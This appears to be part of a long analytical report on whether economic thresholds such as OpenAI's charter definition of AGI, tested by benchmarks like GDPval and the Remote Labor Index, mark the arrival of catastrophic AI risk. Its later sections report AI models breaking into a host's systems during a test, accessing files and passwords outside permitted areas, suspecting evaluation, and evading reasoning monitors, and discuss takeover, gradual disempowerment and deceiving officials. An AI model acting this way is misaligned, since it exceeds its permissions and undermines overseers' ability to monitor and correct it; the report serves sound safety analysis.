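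The cost of supervision can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a clerk costs $26 an hour, the system does an hour of the clerk's work for $3, and an accountant who earns $48 an hour checks it. If checking takes 10 minutes, the total is $11 and the system passes. If checking takes more than about 29 minutes, the total exceeds $26 and the system fails, even if the finished books are perfect.

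This standard gives most of the advance warning that a capability definition gives, and the trial would reveal many obstacles that a laboratory test misses. But if the firms with the messiest records refuse to take part, the sample will make the system look better than it is.

The alternative is a threshold on work that customers buy, such as machines doing more than half of all paid bookkeeping. The tester should count work rather than spending. If machines prepare 60 of every 100 sets of accounts at $100 each, and people prepare the other 40 at $1,000 each, machines do most of the work but account for only 13% of the spending. An AI company could reach the threshold by selling below cost for a year, but counting only customers who renew at a price that covers the running costs would prevent this. A renewal is also fairly good evidence that the system did the job.

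The feasibility standard suits a ministry that has to plan ahead, and the purchase threshold suits anyone claiming that work has already changed. Researchers could publish the dates when each field of work meets each standard, and the time between them would measure the delay that the two sides argue about.

### What would favour each side

Slow adoption would not by itself show that a system falls short of a capability definition, since firms may leave a good system unused for legal reasons. But if firms adopt a system after a trial and then cancel it because it mishandles unusual invoices, the trial overstated what the system could do, and those who distrust claims of capability were right. Surveys would therefore be more useful if they asked firms why they stopped using a system.

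Over the next few years, the case for defining the threshold by what AI could do would be stronger if customers bought most of a field's work from AI within two or three years of a system meeting the feasibility standard in that field, if each generation of agents went into routine use faster than the last, or if software releases and downloads began to catch up with the growth in coding. The case for defining it by what AI has done would be stronger if, by about 2030, most large firms were running agents but the share reporting an effect on earnings was still near 37%, or if systems that passed trials kept failing in ordinary use.

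AI research could break the pattern without wide adoption, because only a handful of companies would need to adopt the system that automates it, and those same companies build it. Toner advises anyone who predicts a sudden change to name the milestone that would trigger it, and her first example is fully automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself, although they expect outside bottlenecks to slow the results even then.

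## What current tests of AI on paid work show about the charter's threshold

OpenAI's charter is usually read as setting a threshold only for what AI could do, so a trial could show that a system meets it. The ideal trial would sample tasks from all paid work in proportion to pay. Judges who didn't know which results were which would then compare the system's unaided work with that of people who do the tasks for a living. If the system did better on tasks that account for more than half of all wages, it would outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work.

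Nobody appears to have run such a trial. The closest attempts are two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) from autumn 2025. OpenAI built GDPval. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data supplier to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

### How GDPval works

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose up to five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total pay. They had a language model classify every task that O*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by how frequent, important and relevant each task is. The resulting 44 occupations include software developers,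 lawyers and registered nurses.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own past work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product that a professional delivered. In one, a sound technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from 220 of them, five for each occupation.

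Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the deliverables without being told who had made them, spending over an hour on each comparison. They could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok's output occasionally included its name. Two graders judging the same deliverable agreed about 71% of the time, so the quality of the work is partly a matter of opinion.

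The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, and the older GPT-4o's was 12.5%. OpenAI itself reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

The 47.6% includes ties, so a model that tied with the professional every time would score 100% without outperforming anyone. The score also measures the share of comparisons, not the share of work in which a model outperforms people. Suppose one system always beats people in 22 of the 44 occupations and always loses in the rest, while another wins half of its comparisons in every occupation. Both would score 50%, but the first outperforms people in half of the occupations and the second in none.

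Each task also counts equally, whatever the occupation earns. Concierges are on the list because their total pay is among the highest of the digital occupations in real estate. Their five tasks affect the score as much as the nurses' five, although American nurses collectively earn about 180 times as much.

### How much a person still has to do

GDPval's cost figures bear on the charter's requirement of autonomy. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that GPT-5 produced a deliverable 90 times faster than an expert and at less than 1/400 of the cost. But someone has to find out whether the deliverable is any good. If an expert reviews it and redoes the task whenever it falls short, the expected time is

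*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the expert's review time, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the time the expert needs to do the task alone. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. With GPT-5's win rate, the total comes to about 360 minutes, so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. With GPT-4o the expert would be slower than working alone.

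The model saves time in this arrangement only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is about 28% for GPT-5. The calculation slightly understates the time saved, because an expert would often repair a weak draft instead of starting again, but it leaves out the harm from a disastrous mistake that the reviewer misses.

When other experts reviewed a sample of the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic. About 3% of the sample was catastrophic, with errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Most often, the experts judged GPT-5's work usable but not as good as the professional's.

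### What a perfect score would prove

According to Patwardhan and colleagues, people in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimates for May 2024, which they used, cover about 154 million jobs at a mean of about $67,900, or roughly $10.5 trillion in total. The occupations therefore account for about 29% of the American wage bill. Without nurses the figure is about 25%. (The nine sectors produce about 76% of GDP, but that figure includes the work of everyone else in them and the income of owners.)

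The 29% figure overstates the share of wages paid for the kind of work GDPval tests, because GDPval tests only the digital part of each occupation. If digital tasks make up only the required minimum of 60% of each occupation, and we divide its pay among its tasks by the same weights, that work accounts for about 17% of all wages. The true figure probably lies between 17% and 29%. Even a perfect score could not establish that AI outperforms people at "most" economically valuable work in the United States, because at least 71% of wages are paid for other work.

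The 44 occupations are a sample, and a system good at all of them seems likely to be good at other desk jobs such as bookkeeping. But even all the jobs that people can do from home together account for less than half of all American wages, according to Dingel and Neiman's estimate.

The sample also covers only a small share of the tasks within each occupation. Its 220 tasks cover 208, or 14%, of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted. The researchers left out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on private data, on specialised software or on knowledge that workers rarely write down. For example, the test could include a nurse's written summary of a consultation but not the work of calming the patient.

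Finally, the person who writes a GDPval request has already worked out what needs doing. Professionals who graded the tasks considered 89% of them well specified. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, removing hints about where to find data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026), concludes that progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index should come with greater usefulness in practice, but that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can automate whole professions.

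A perfect score, if it consisted of wins and not ties, would still show that a firm could expect better work from AI than from an experienced professional on a varied set of clearly described computer tasks.

### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from finished freelance jobs. They recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, bought samples of their past work and added some projects from elsewhere. After filtering, 240 projects remained, ranging from game development and architecture to video, audio and data analysis. Each includes the written brief, the files a freelancer needs and the product a professional delivered. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

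In one project, a client wants a new 3D model of her engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. The AI agent gets the brief and a reference photograph, and it isn't allowed to ask questions. Human evaluators compare its files with the professional's. The agent passes only if its work meets the brief as well as the professional's does and a "reasonable client" would accept it. Evaluators forgive small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. The share of projects that an agent passes is its *automation rate*.

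At launch the best agent, Manus, completed 6 of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value. Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes.

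Evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but this is little evidence of their skill because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. It is more reassuring that Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass and found no wrongly failed work in a random sample of 50 projects.

Automation rates have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both put the latest result at 16.1%, which Import AI dates to July 2026. The gap between 15.8% and 16.1% is less than one project. With only 240 projects, the margin of error is about five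 percentage points either way, but even the bottom of that range is several times the launch result.

Some of the improvement comes from a more generous test setup rather than better models. In 2025 an attempt cost $2.34 on average. In 2026 the testers allowed up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave agents a powerful graphics chip when needed. They also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. A test of capability can reasonably give agents every advantage, but the price then matters. If an attempt with Fable 5 cost $100, each accepted project would cost about $633, the same as the average freelancer's fee, excluding the cost of sorting good work from bad.

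### Why the two results were so far apart

The two benchmarks tested GPT-5 within months of each other:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | A clearly specified deliverable | Everything a client commissioned |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Judges | People in the same occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| What counts as success | Judges prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | A reasonable client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the professional's work |
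| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Best model at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Project size could in principle explain the whole gap. Suppose a freelance project consists of five parts, each about as hard as a GDPval task, and the client rejects the project if any part is bad. A model that succeeds on each part 47.6% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the project 2.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as Manus did. Models did win less often on longer GDPval tasks.

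However, the newer results from the Center for AI Safety suggest that length alone is not what makes these projects hard. Agents were as successful on projects that had taken people longer, if anything slightly more so. They finished some long jobs, such as digital art and coding, in minutes, but failed at short ones such as transcribing music.

The difference between preference and acceptance probably explains less than one might expect. Preference can be the easier standard, since judges may prefer a machine's report when neither version is good enough to use, but it can also be harder, since they may prefer the professional's report when a client would have paid for either. GPT-5 won 39% of its GDPval comparisons, and experts considered about 29% of its losing entries unfit for use. On these figures, at most 18% of all its deliverables were unfit, so a client might have accepted about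 four out of five. The Remote Labor Index is stricter than client acceptance alone, because a deliverable must also satisfy the brief as well as the professional's version does. Its standard is therefore fairly close to GDPval's "win or tie".

Differences in the kind of work seem more important. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many of the freelance projects require 3D models, animation or sound. To check a floor plan, an agent has to open it in the right program, look at it and notice that a wall is in the wrong place. Agents were poor at this, and their successes in 2025 were mostly in audio editing, images, written reports and code for charts.

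Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so they would have provided little information. That makes sense for tracking progress, but it lowers the measured share of remote work that AI can automate. If, hypothetically, writing had made up a fifth of the projects and Manus could do 80% of it, its automation rate would have been 18% instead of 2.5%. They also excluded projects that involve teamwork or talking to the client, such as tutoring, and including those would probably have lowered the rate.

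The freelancers' work was also cheaper. They earned about $22 an hour on average, while Patwardhan and colleagues valued the experts' time at about $54. Neither set of tasks is representative of computer work, and GPT-5 would probably have scored between 1.7% and 39% on a sample that was.

### The missing score for GPT-6 Astra

As TechRepublic noticed, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval score. OpenAI gives no reason for the omission. The "Professional" table on Astra's launch page lists seven other results, including tests of workflow automation, computer-aided design and reading sheet music. Two of the seven, for design and data science, come from internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

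A partial substitute appeared within a week. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes 220 tasks on which a panel of judges compares models' deliverables in pairs. The results are converted to Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra had scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time.

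This does not show that Astra is worse at office work, because it may have stopped sooner. It took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. On another of the company's tests, which simulates projects lasting several weeks, Astra gained about 90 points, although judges liked the presentation of its work less. OpenAI may have left GDPval out because the result was disappointing, or because the benchmark had become too easy or too expensive to grade.

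No human professionals take part in GDPval-AA, so a system's rank, high or low, doesn't show whether it outperforms people on most tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* sets its scale by giving the AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, which means judges should prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. Astra is not among the 15 highest-ranked entries.

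An AI grader cannot easily replace the missing human comparison either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, while human graders had given it 6.25%. In one submission, GPT-5.5 included an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Graders could catch this only by opening the 3D file, which automated judges cannot do reliably. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so automated graders may be good enough for comparing models.

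### The charter's wording, element by element

The table shows how much of the charter's definition each benchmark tests:

| Element | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | **Partly tested.** The model works alone, but a person has already defined the task | **Partly tested.** The agent completes a whole project alone, but from a full brief and without dealing with the client |
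| Outperforming | **Tested** for quality against experienced professionals, if one counts only wins | **Partly tested.** Matching the professional is enough to pass |
| Most | **Untested.** The occupations earn about 29% of US wages | **Untested.** The projects do not represent any known share of all work |
| Economically valuable | **Tested.** Total pay determines which occupations qualify | **Tested.** Most projects are jobs that freelancers did for pay |
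| Work | **Partly tested.** Digital deliverables only | **Partly tested.** Digital freelance projects only, without teamwork |

Neither benchmark tests the charter's "most", however high the scores rise. To test it, OpenAI or someone else would have to add physical work, care and conversation, and weight the results by pay. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, July 2026) covers many more tasks than GDPval, with over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of more than 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET. But it includes only text-based tasks that a language model could address, so it too leaves out most of what the other two omit. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues found that AI tends to improve gradually across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps. If that continues, there will be no obvious day when AI crosses the halfway mark, and small differences in how testers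 count will move the date by months or years.

In late 2026, the evidence supports the claim that the best AI systems often produce work that experienced professionals consider as good as a colleague's or better, at least on computer tasks that someone has described clearly and supplied the files for. The evidence that these systems can work autonomously is weaker. In July the best agent failed at about five out of six freelance projects. Newer models may do better, but that result is far below the charter's threshold of "most" work, even if only the digital work tested is counted.

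These results fall well short of showing that AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They do not rule out the claim under its least demanding reading, which counts only computer work and lets a person define the task and check the result. Under that reading, OpenAI could considerably strengthen its case by publishing a GDPval score for Astra from human graders, with wins and ties reported separately. If physical work also counts, even a perfect score would not prove the claim.

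## Whether economic thresholds mark the arrival of catastrophic risk

On 1 September 2026, two days before Greg Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, the company gave GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating for cybersecurity. The published tests did not show that AI outperformed people at most paid work. So OpenAI was confident that the model was dangerous while people still disagreed about whether it met the company's economic definition of AGI.

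Forecasters often use an economic threshold to estimate when AI will begin to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Governments can watch the economy for a warning if the threshold and the danger arrive together, but that warning will come too late if the danger arrives first.

### Skills that earn money and skills that do harm

The simplest reason to expect economic thresholds and catastrophic risk to arrive together is that the same abilities contribute to both. Someone who can plan a factory can also plan a weapons plant, and someone who can persuade customers can also persuade officials. Software security is the clearest case. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as saying that Anthropic's new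 model roughly doubled the previous version's results in finding flaws. Mozilla looks for flaws to fix them, but an attacker could use the same skill to break in.

If a system outperforms people at *every* kind of paid work, it must outperform them at finding security flaws and engineering viruses, because employers pay people to do both. AI must therefore have these dangerous skills by the time it meets this threshold, but it could acquire them much earlier.

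A threshold of "most" work does not even give a latest date for the arrival of catastrophic risk, because a system could meet it without having dangerous skills. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 180,000 information security analysts in the United States, who earn about 0.2% of the country's wages, and most of them never look for unknown software flaws. In principle, a system could outperform people at 99% of American work without being able to attack a computer. A system could also be the best hacker in the world and fall short of the threshold because it can do nothing else.

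AI could cross an economic threshold without posing a catastrophic risk. If clerks earned 60% of a country's wages, a set of narrow office programs that outperformed them would outperform people at "most" work, measured by pay, even though none of the programs could design a weapon or plan a campaign.

Such extreme cases are unlikely with today's general models, because their abilities tend to improve together. A single system able to do most paid work would probably also have some dangerous skills. Progress at paid work is therefore useful evidence of danger, but the share of work AI can do is still a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

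### Access through wide use

Another argument for economic thresholds, and for effect definitions in particular, is that an AI system gains access as it is used more. A system that runs a million businesses has their passwords, their bank accounts and the trust of their staff, whereas one in a locked laboratory can do little. A widely used system is also hard to remove. A company can switch its machines off for a week after a security scare if they do 5% of its work, but if they do 90% and the people who used to do that work have left, switching them off means closing the business.

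However, a system can do harm without wide use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had not been deployed to customers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) accepts that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could cause cyber harm during development as well as after release. Wide use probably matters more for how much damage a system could do, and how easily people could stop it, than for whether it could do any.

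### When losing the work is itself the danger

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) connects economics and catastrophe more closely. It argues that the loss of people's economic role is itself dangerous, even if no AI system ever seeks power and capabilities never jump suddenly.

They start from the observation that economies and governments serve people reasonably well, but not automatically. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also by being needed. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and about 60% goes to pay for labour. Firms sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because firms need their work.

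If AI does the work instead, workers no longer receive most of the income. Firms that keep people in charge lose out to rivals whose machines decide faster, and fewer people train for jobs they expect to disappear. Governments also have less reason to educate and listen to their citizens, because they don't need them as much as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

Suppose wages make up $60 of every $100 of output and a government taxes all income at 30%. It collects $18 from workers and $12 from owners. If automation cuts wages to $10, it collects $3 from workers and $27 from owners. Its revenue is still $30, but it now depends almost entirely on owners, who can also spend part of their profits lobbying against laws that protect jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of feedback between the economy, culture and the state would make the process very hard to stop.

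In the milder outcome they describe, *relative* disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but lose their say over what the economy does. In the more extreme one, *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread use of AI to job losses and then to people being unable to afford to survive. It concludes that much of the remedy would have to come from how society integrates AI and provides for people, since no single system causes the harm.

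The step from losing work to losing income is the easiest to question, because people could own shares in the machines or receive a basic income from the state. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay prosperous this way in the milder case.

The step from losing work to losing political power is harder to judge, because nobody has seen a society that does not need human labour. States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Saudi Arabia has no elected national government. Norway is a stable democracy, but it was already democratic when it found oil, and it still needs its citizens' work. Pensioners also keep a great deal of political influence after they stop working, though they live among workers who expect to become pensioners. These cases suggest that people can keep political power when their labour is not needed, at least for a while and with good institutions.

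The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, notes that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people were still essential for 30% of tasks, those tasks could become the scarce and well-paid part of the economy, and the people doing them would have considerable bargaining power.

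If the argument is right, the threshold to watch is an effect of AI, such as a change in workers' share of income. The charter's definition is less useful because it concerns only capability. A growth threshold could mislead, because relative disempowerment may occur while the economy booms. Average wages could mislead too. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues chart, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Nobody knows whether people would permanently lose their influence when machines did half of all work or nearly all of it, so the argument doesn't provide a date.

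### A point of no return before growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that forecasters should look for the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He was responding partly to Cotra's growth-based definition of transformative AI. He thought this point could come before economic output changes at all and long before any visible disaster, for example on the day a developer finishes training a misaligned system or puts it to use.

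Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI's capabilities, but they may require different capabilities and follow them after different delays. Suppose AI that can transform industry appears in 2028 and takes seven years to spread, while AI that can win political control appears in 2030 and takes two years to do so. People would then lose control in 2032, three years before growth accelerates, even though the economic capability came first. Anyone who expects the two events to happen together therefore has to explain why both the capabilities and the delays should match.

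Economic thresholds might not mark the arrival of catastrophic risk, in part because AI could be dangerous while it is still too expensive to replace most workers. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the millions of workers it replaces, but a political faction might need only one brilliant adviser. Kokotajlo imagines an adviser that costs $1 million a day to run, or $365 million a year. A government could easily afford that, but no firm would pay that much to replace a clerk.

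Catastrophic risk could also arrive before an economic threshold because power can be seized faster than an economy can be transformed. New products need testing and factories, and established firms defend their markets, all of which slows economic change, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. A misaligned system might not have to conquer anything. If officials were worried about how its developers had trained it, it would only have to convince them that the method had worked, and many respected people might already be saying that it had.

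Some of his scenarios don't require an AI with its own aims. Rival powers could keep their best systems secret, so that the economy never benefits from them. AI persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on safety measures. A later post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, adds that regulation might keep very capable tools out of housing and medicine, in which case strong AI might not make everybody rich.

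Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European empire. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, replied that growth was already speeding up by 1700 and that figures for individual countries are more reliable. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, but thought most of his points survived. He also warned against relying heavily on such analogies. This one is weaker than it looks, because anyone tracking the ships and silver arriving in Seville could have noticed the change long before it affected world output.

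The best objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to take control, so it should produce some extra growth before it can take control. Kokotajlo answers that noticeable growth would require automating an unusually large fraction of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then AI might well be able to do at least one thing that leads to a point of no return. A simple calculation about bottlenecks supports him. If the economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, automating 30% of the work raises output by at most 43%, or 3.6% a year over a decade. That would be a boom, but well below the 10% a year that Nadella asked for.

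His list of scenarios shows that ordinary growth figures are no reason to feel safe, but it does not show that the danger will come before growth accelerates. He gives no probabilities for the scenarios and accepts that the point of no return could come years after the acceleration. He also agrees with a critic that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better indicator than world output. Market value has moved earlier than output, but it reflects investors' estimates of future profits rather than of danger.

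### Research that never leaves the laboratory

AI that does AI research would take the longest to show up in official statistics, because the company that builds it can use it without selling it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says people remain central to the research, but when it asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

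The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If a laboratory had 2,000 researchers who all used $23,000 a day for 250 days a year, the total would be $11.5 billion, or about 0.01% of world output. If the laboratory then dismissed all 2,000, the change would be too small to see in the national unemployment rate, even though its systems might now be improving much faster than before.

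AI companies therefore measure this directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model is far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR (2026) used five tasks over ten working days to examine whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. In effect, Anthropic is applying Nilsson's employment test to a few occupations within the company. This is a kind of economic threshold, and it is much more useful for safety than a share of all work because those occupations determine how quickly AI improves.

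OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the November 2026 system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. High is one level below Critical, so the rating does not mean that OpenAI has automated its research.

### The danger ratings of 2026

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. A model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

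On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have encountered those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones. During that second test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials with security experts, Astra escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer after the browser opened a single file.

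OpenAI can gain from impressive claims about its own model, so independent evidence is valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute tested the models without the guardrails of the public versions, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

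Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities in July, and did the same for Opus 5.5 in September. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company stopped people from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

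Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's judgment depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on an earlier system card, objects that Anthropic used to ask whether a model could significantly help attackers and now asks whether it could substitute for scarce, world-class experts. The new test is harder to meet, so it could delay a finding of danger. OpenAI's changing descriptions of AGI created a similar problem for its economic threshold.

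At least one kind of risk, the misuse of a specialised skill, arrived before any economic threshold had clearly been crossed. When these companies published their ratings, it was disputed whether AI had met the charter's threshold, growth was far below 10%, and nobody had run Mann's hiring test on any scale. The evidence is strongest for cybersecurity, where an independent body confirmed a very high level of skill. CB-1 is a much lower standard, and Anthropic judged that the model still lacked the expertise needed for the worst cases.

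A model can be an excellent hacker and still obey its operators, so the ratings do not show whether people are close to losing control of AI. Tests of behaviour give more direct evidence, but their results are mixed. OpenAI gave models extremely hard security tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Help Net Security reports that in a similar test of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside its permitted area in 39% of cases, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

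But Mythos 5.2 also suspected that it was being tested more often than earlier models did, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, at least in some of the tests that Mowshowitz discusses. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", but in July it called the alignment risk "very low". METR did not assess the alignment of Opus 5.5. So the events of 2026 support Kokotajlo's claim that dangerous capabilities can precede growth, but they have not tested his claim about a point of no return.

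### Four combinations

The table compares whether a system outperforms people at most paid work, the economic threshold used here, with whether it has a skill that could contribute to a catastrophe.

| | No such dangerous skill | Dangerous skill present |
|---|---|---|
| **Economic threshold not crossed** | GPT-4o in 2024, which OpenAI rated below High in every category of danger | GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Critical in cybersecurity but not shown to outperform people at most paid work |
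| **Economic threshold crossed** | Tractors, threshers and power looms, judged by the work of 1800 | A future system that can cheaply do almost any job, including a virologist's or a hacker's |

If the economic threshold marked the arrival of danger well, the top-right and bottom-left cells would be empty. The bottom-left example depends on an obsolete list of work, although a set of narrow clerical programs could be a modern example in a country with enough clerks. The top-right example needs neither of these conditions, but it fails under the easiest readings of the charter, which put Astra in the bottom row.

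A government that relied on the threshold would get no warning of a system like Astra. The clerical programs would set off a false alarm about weapons, but the government would still face a real employment problem. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, the alarm might even be justified, because the loss of work could be dangerous even if the programs had no dangerous skills.

### What safety rules measure instead

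OpenAI and Anthropic base their safety rules on capability levels, not on the share of work AI does. These levels come closest to measuring the danger itself, but the companies write them, run most of the tests and judge the results.

The EU's AI Act relies more on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and nobody has to build a test for each possible harm. But the compute needed for a given level of skill falls as methods improve. If it halved every year, a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^24 in three years and fall below the threshold with the same abilities. Partly for this reason, the European Commission can also designate models on other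 grounds, including how many business users they have.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk by harm. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, if the model contributes in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The most demanding duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

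The revenue condition is an economic threshold, but its purpose is to spare small companies from compliance. A company with revenue of $20 million that trained an equally dangerous model would escape the heaviest duties.

| Threshold | When people can know it has been met | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | After testing, often before release | The company usually sets the level and can reword it |
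| Training compute | Before or during training | Better methods need less compute for the same ability |
| Expected harm | Only as a forecast until an incident happens | Nobody has good data on disasters that have not happened |
| Developer's revenue | When the yearly accounts are ready | Shows who can afford to comply, not which model is dangerous |
| Share of paid work | After large trials of many occupations | A dangerous skill may account for a tiny share |
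| Economic growth | Years later, after revisions | Danger may come before growth or without it |

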